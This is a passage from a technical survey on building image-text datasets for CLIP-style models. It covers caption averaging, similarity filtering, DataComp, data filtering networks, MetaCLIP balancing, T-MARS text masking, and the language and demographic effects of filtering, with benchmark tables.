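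Some of this instability comes from vague captions rather than model errors. Two COCO captions for the same photo are "An All Nippon Airways 777 sitting at a gate on the tarmac" and "a large air plane on a run way". Many other photos fit the second caption, so even a perfect model might rank one of them above the original. A model should be less confident when a caption fits many images, but Yu and colleagues also found that models were often confident when they retrieved the wrong image. This happened particularly when the image embedding was similar to a part of the caption's embedding that the other captions didn't share.

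They describe how far the match can fall with a formula. Let a be the image's similarity to the average of its captions. Let ρ be the length of the part of a caption's embedding that departs from this average, and b be how strongly the image embedding points in the directions of such departures. The lowest possible similarity is then

$$a\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \rho b$$

For example, with a = 0.30, ρ = 0.5 and b = 0.10, the similarity can fall from 0.30 to 0.21. If the image embedding did not reflect the departures at all (b = 0), the similarity could fall only to 0.26.

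Their training method, which follows from this formula, aligns each image with the average of its captions and penalises similarity to what is specific to any one caption. It also uses a higher temperature when the captions disagree, which weakens the pressure to match them exactly. A small added layer learns to estimate the average from a single caption, because users normally enter only one. For web images with one caption, a program creates more versions by paraphrasing it, translating it into German and back, or deleting details such as colours and counts.

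In their tests, this made the rank of the correct photo vary less between captions. Using single captions as targets instead of the average lowered mean accuracy on 14 datasets from 76.2% to 75.2%, so averaging accounts for only a modest part of the method's results. Yu and colleagues also claim 64% accuracy on ImageNet under adversarial attack, where an ordinary CLIP model scores zero. This claim needs independent confirmation because the training loss they describe contains no adversarial examples and they give two different values for the strength of the attack.

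Stable matching can also discard useful details. If only one of five captions names the airline, the penalty favors image embeddings that omit it, so a search for "All Nippon Airways" may become less accurate. In Santurkar and colleagues' experiment with generated captions, the best single captions were both consistent and complete. This suggests adding missing details to the other captions where possible instead of training the model to ignore them.

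## Filtering and balancing image-text datasets

Developers can also leave the captions as they are and choose which image-text pairs to train on. A web crawl contains far more pairs than most developers can use, and many are useless, such as a photo captioned with its file name. Filtering discards pairs that seem unhelpful, while balancing limits how many pairs name each common concept. Both can raise accuracy without new text, but they also change which languages, places and people remain in the data.

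### Filtering by image-text similarity

The most common filter uses an existing CLIP model to judge whether a caption matches its image:

1. The model computes an embedding of the image and an embedding of the caption.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity of the two.
3. The program keeps the pair if the similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise discards it.

LAION used a filtering threshold of 0.3 for its dataset of 400 million image-text pairs and 0.28 for its dataset of 2 billion English pairs, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024). *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that such filters typically keep 10% to 30% of the original data.

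*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that filtering and contrastive training have the same objective. Training changes the model to make the given pairs more similar, whereas filtering keeps the model fixed and selects the pairs it already scores as similar. If the scoring model gives low scores to some kinds of accurate captions, the next model will be trained on few of them.

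### DataComp's fixed training budget

A filtered dataset is smaller than the original, so a fair comparison has to control for the amount of training. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) did this by fixing everything except the choice of image-text pairs. Their largest pool contains 12.8 billion pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022, with explicit material and near copies of test images removed. The three smaller pools are random samples of it.

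Participants in the benchmark's filtering track choose a subset of a pool, then train a standard model on a fixed number of examples. When that number is 12.8 billion, training passes through a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs twice and one of 3.2 billion pairs four times.

Repeating examples from a smaller subset lowers accuracy less than one might expect. In the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, a model trained on a random tenth scored 42.6% on ImageNet, compared with 45.9% for the whole pool. Training on the tenth with the highest similarity scores gave 52.8%, and training on the top 30% gave 57.8%. No random subset did better than the whole pool, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept.

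The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tested also selected images by content. They divided the image embeddings into 100,000 clusters and found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image. They kept a pair only if it was in one of those clusters and in the top 30% by image-text similarity. Applied to the largest pool, this filter produced DataComp-1B, a dataset of 1.4 billion pairs. A ViT-L/14 model trained on it scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for the unfiltered pool and 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation.

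### Accuracy and effective robustness

DataComp-1B also raised average accuracy on shifted images from 61.2% to 67.9% across the five shifted test sets described earlier and a related one, ImageNet-O.

But this is about what one would expect from the higher ImageNet accuracy. Gadre and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on differently filtered data followed a single trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted test sets. All were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but a better filter mainly raised both accuracies along that trend.

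Their results for the pool of 1.28 billion pairs can be used to check this for individual filters. The last column of the table gives the estimated shifted accuracy that a model trained on unfiltered data would have at the same ImageNet accuracy. The estimate comes from a line through the logit-transformed accuracies of the unfiltered models from the two largest pools.

| Filter | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Estimate for unfiltered data |
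|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| English text, caption length and image size | 51.6% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| Captions that name an ImageNet-21K category | 56.1% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| Top 30% by similarity | 57.8% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Images similar to ImageNet | 57.2% | 45.4% | 47.2% |
| Images similar to ImageNet and top 30% by similarity | 63.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The first three filters changed effective robustness by no more than 0.3 points. The two that selected images similar to ImageNet's fell almost 2 points below the estimate. This selection makes the training data more like the standard test set, so accuracy rises faster there than on sketches or unusual photos. The estimate is rough because the two unfiltered models differ in size. A filter that lowers effective robustness may still be the best choice, because the last row has the highest accuracy on both measures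 despite being 1.6 points below its estimate.

### Training a model to select data

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a CLIP model that is a better classifier isn't necessarily better at scoring pairs for similarity filtering. They filtered the pool of 128 million pairs with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. The filter's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the new model's accuracy. One filter worked as well as OpenAI's CLIP despite having 30% lower ImageNet accuracy.

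The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. The researchers began with 10 million pairs from Conceptual Captions and replaced a growing share with unfiltered web pairs. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined gradually as that share grew, but adding even a small amount of unfiltered data made it only slightly more useful than no filter.

A likely reason is that a model can classify a photo of a dog by scoring "a photo of a dog" above other sensible prompts, whereas to filter web data it has to give low scores to captions like "IMG_2041" or "free shipping". Training on unfiltered pairs rewards the model for treating such captions as matches.

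Fang, Jose and colleagues built their best filter in four steps:

1. They started with a small OpenAI CLIP model and trained it on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified.
2. They fine-tuned it on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, with templates as captions for the ImageNet images.
3. They used it to score the 12.8 billion DataComp pairs and kept the top 15%, or about 1.9 billion.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on those pairs.

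A ViT-L/14 trained on this dataset, DFN-2B, scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the shifted sets, 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than with DataComp-1B. ImageNet accuracy again improved more than shifted accuracy. The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Adding them to DFN-2B changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The same is true of ImageNet itself. On the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, the team compared fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet with adding the ImageNet images to the final training set.

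| Test set | Filter without ImageNet | Filter fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet added to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4% | 67.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.7% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.4% | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 25.7% | 28.4% | 27.2% |

Adding ImageNet to the training set raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points, but it had little effect on accuracy for ObjectNet or sketches and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuning the filter raised accuracy on every test set. The filter selects image-text pairs from a varied web collection, so the final model still learns from many kinds of images.

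The 357 million verified pairs are not public, but a good filter can be trained without them. The team trained another filter on Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock pairs. Models trained on the pairs it selected from the pool of 1.28 billion scored 59.1% on ImageNet and 48.1% on the shifted sets, compared with 57.8% and 46.6% for models trained on the pairs OpenAI's CLIP selected.

### Matching captions to a list of concepts

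MetaCLIP selects pairs by their text alone, so it needs no scoring model. It follows the method that OpenAI outlined for the original CLIP dataset, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a search for about 500,000 queries with up to 20,000 pairs for each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers compile a list of words and phrases.
2. A program searches every caption for the entries on the list and discards captions that contain none of them.
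3. The program counts the captions that match each entry.
4. It keeps all the captions for entries at or below the cap, and a random sample of the captions for entries above it.

If an entry has n matching captions and the cap is t, the program keeps each caption with probability

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n}\right)$$

Suppose the cap is 100, and a dataset names three concepts 10,000, 500 and 20 times, with only one concept in each caption.

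| Captions that name the concept | Probability of keeping each | Expected number kept | Share of data before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 95.1% | 45.5% |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 4.8% | 45.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0.2% | 9.1% |

The most common concept is now five times as frequent as the rarest, down from 500 times. If the developers train on the same total number of examples as before, they will show each remaining pair about 48 times. The rarest concept will then appear about 960 times instead of 20, but always in the same 20 images. The cap also removes 9,900 images of the most common concept, some of which may show it in unusual settings. A higher cap preserves more of this variety but leaves the data less balanced.

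Real captions often name several concepts. If the program keeps every pair it selects for at least one concept, it always keeps a pair whose caption names both the most common and the rarest concept in the example. The most common concept can therefore exceed its cap. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the overall effect as moving the distribution of keywords closer to uniform.

Large models trained this way are competitive. Fang, Jose and colleagues list a MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 at 80.5% on ImageNet and 70.0% on the shifted sets. Their own model of that size, trained on a larger filtered dataset, reached 83.4% and 71.3% at a lower image resolution. The developers also started from different web data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method.

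The more recent *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a dataset of about 10 billion pairs from Facebook and Instagram, with captions split into sentences before balancing. Balancing improved the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings by 7.3%. In a separate test, similarity filtering combined with label smoothing, which makes the training targets less strict, raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. These gains are in standard accuracy, and the earlier experiment on showing rare concepts more often also measured accuracy on those concepts rather than on shifted images.

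Filtering captions by a list of concepts requires choosing the list in advance, and a narrow list can reduce accuracy even on the concepts it contains. One of DataComp's filters kept only pairs with English captions that named one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This reduced a pool of 1.28 billion pairs to 43 million, and a model trained on them scored 41.9% on ImageNet, 4 points below one trained on the unfiltered pool. A list based on the much larger ImageNet-21K kept 317 million pairs and raised the score to 56.1%. The shorter list left so few pairs that training repeated each one about 30 times. It also removed images of other concepts, even though such images can help a model recognise the listed classes.

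### Pairs matched only by printed text

A similarity filter gives a high score to a book cover captioned with its title, because CLIP can recognize the printed title. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 LAION pairs by hand to see how common such cases are. In 20.7% of the pairs, printed text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched it, as with a wine bottle labeled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine".

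Discarding every image with matching text would lose the wine bottle as well as the book cover. T-MARS, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, tries to separate them:

1. A text detector finds the regions of the image that contain writing, without reading the words.
2. A program fills each region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. A CLIP model scores the similarity of the masked image and the original caption.
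4. The program discards the half of the dataset with the lowest scores and keeps the other images in their original, unmasked form.

The book cover's score should fall sharply, while the wine bottle should still match its caption. To test the value of such images, the researchers added different kinds of pairs to 180,000 pairs from ImageNet-Captions. Each text-only pair, made by printing a caption on an unrelated picture, reduced accuracy about as much as a pair with the wrong image, and over three times as much as a good pair increased it. Images whose text and visual content both matched the caption were about as useful as images without text.

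Masking improved accuracy. A ResNet-50 model trained on a LAION subset of 64 million pairs scored 26.3% on ImageNet. Training on only the half with the highest ordinary similarity scores gave 25.7%, and training on the half that T-MARS selected gave 32.5%. Accuracy on the shifted sets was 23.2%, 22.8% and 27.5%, respectively. LAION's creators had already filtered these pairs by similarity, so a second similarity filter could correct little, while the masked score added new information.

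T-MARS also discards many useful images. Of the 500 pairs the researchers examined, it removed 95 of the 103 whose captions matched only the text in the image, but also 50 of the 96 whose captions matched both the text and the visual content, and 76 of the 234 whose captions matched an image with no text. The filter may be a poor choice for a model that has to read shop signs or product labels, since it removes many of the images that would teach it to read.

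### Captions in languages other than English

OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English captions, so the model may give an accurate caption in Thai a low similarity score. Hong and colleagues measured the effect by applying DataComp's similarity filter, which keeps the highest-scoring 30% of pairs, to DataComp's pool of 12.8 million pairs. English made up 35.5% of a random sample of the captions, and 48% of the English captions passed the filter. These figures imply that about 20% of the other captions passed, and that English made up about 57% of the filtered data. A developer who filters only by CLIP similarity can therefore end up with mostly English data.

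Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of keeping only English captions. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, a large Google collection of web images and text. One had only English pairs, another had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second but with captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples and repeated the training three times for each version.

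| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects around the world (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
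| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

Keeping only English pairs raised accuracy on the two most widely used benchmarks, whose photos come mostly from a few Western countries, but lowered it on the other four. For example, the model trained only on English pairs mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower.

The last two columns use the same images, which helps separate the effect of the text from that of the images. Translating the captions raised landmark accuracy by 3.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 1.4. The landmark test used English names, so translation probably made it easier to connect those names with the images. All the text in the first and last columns is in English, so the difference between them comes from adding images and captions from other parts of the web.

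English filtering reduced accuracy most on photos from poorer households. On Dollar Street, the English-only model was 29.9% accurate on photos from the lowest income group and 62.4% on those from the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on translated data from all languages.

Translating non-English captions into English can preserve descriptions that English speakers might not write. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) found that captions in different languages differ in what they describe as well as in their wording. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) argues for including multilingual data. MetaCLIP 2 (2025) extends concept balancing to non-English captions without scoring them with a model trained mainly on English.

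One model may be able to do well on both groups of benchmarks. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained on all languages and then fine-tuned briefly on English pairs could match or exceed the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO, while remaining better on the culturally diverse tests. Models trained first on English pairs and then fine-tuned on data from around the world still did worse on those tests than models trained on all languages from the start.

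### Text and images about social groups

Similarity filtering also changes how often different groups of people appear in the data. Hong and colleagues searched the captions for words about identity and found that pairs whose captions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" were much less likely to pass the filter than pairs with other identity words.

They ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42.1% more of these images male than female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9%. About 29% of the male-labelled images passed the filter, compared with about 25% of the female-labelled ones. That gap is only 3.8 points, but a small gap can matter when most of the data fails the filter.

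Among images of the youngest people, those labelled female were more common than those labelled male and more likely to pass the filter. From about age 20 upwards, the reverse was true. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that groups that start with fewer images also lose a larger share of them.

Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category of website. Their captions describe pictures in plain terms so that customers can find them, much like the descriptive captions discussed earlier. Websites from Western countries generally had higher pass rates than others. This difference was smaller and didn't always appear when only English text was compared, so language explains part of it.

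These results don't show that CLIP filtering removes photos because of who is in them. Software estimated people's gender and age, which it does less accurately for some groups than for others. Pages about different groups may also differ in how carefully their alt text is written. The audit examined the data, not the models trained on it, so it didn't measure how much the missing pairs reduce accuracy for each group.

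### Limits of selecting existing captions

A CLIP filter can't reliably remove errors that CLIP can't detect. In the earlier tests on left and right, CLIP chose the correct caption for single photos about half the time. If a web caption wrongly places a mug to the left of a plate, its similarity score will probably be about the same as an accurate caption's, so the filter will keep both or discard both.

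Some recent methods score captions in more detail. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, which removes obvious mismatches. It then replaces individual phrases in each caption and measures how much the match changes. Captions rank higher when these replacements change the match more, and the final dataset contains half of the original pairs. Because the method needs a model that responds to the replaced phrase, it should work better for objects and colours than for positions.

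*TuringViT* (2026) addresses captions that are accurate but vague. "A nice view" may match a photo of a valley, but it would also match thousands of other photos. The method compares each pair with a pool of other images and captions, and favours captions that fit their own image better than the rest. It combines this selection with machine-written captions.

Filtering can make a rare kind of detail more common in a dataset, but only up to a point. Kamath and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of LAION captions describe positions. Keeping a tenth of such a dataset, including all of those captions, would raise their share to only 1%. Filtering also can't add details that no caption mentions. Selecting captions for how informative their text is doesn't necessarily help either. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tried this on DataComp's smallest pool and did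 not improve on ordinary CLIP scores.

Discarding a pair because of its caption also discards the image. In the earlier recaptioning experiments, many images that a similarity filter would have discarded were useful once they had machine-written captions.

The best filter also depends on the task. A model trained on DataComp-1B, which was filtered from DataComp's largest pool, scored 3.7 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on data filtered from the same pool with LAION's rules, but 1.2 points lower on retrieval. Developers who choose a filter by its ImageNet score may lose accuracy on other tasks, and on the household objects and landmarks that are rare in ImageNet.
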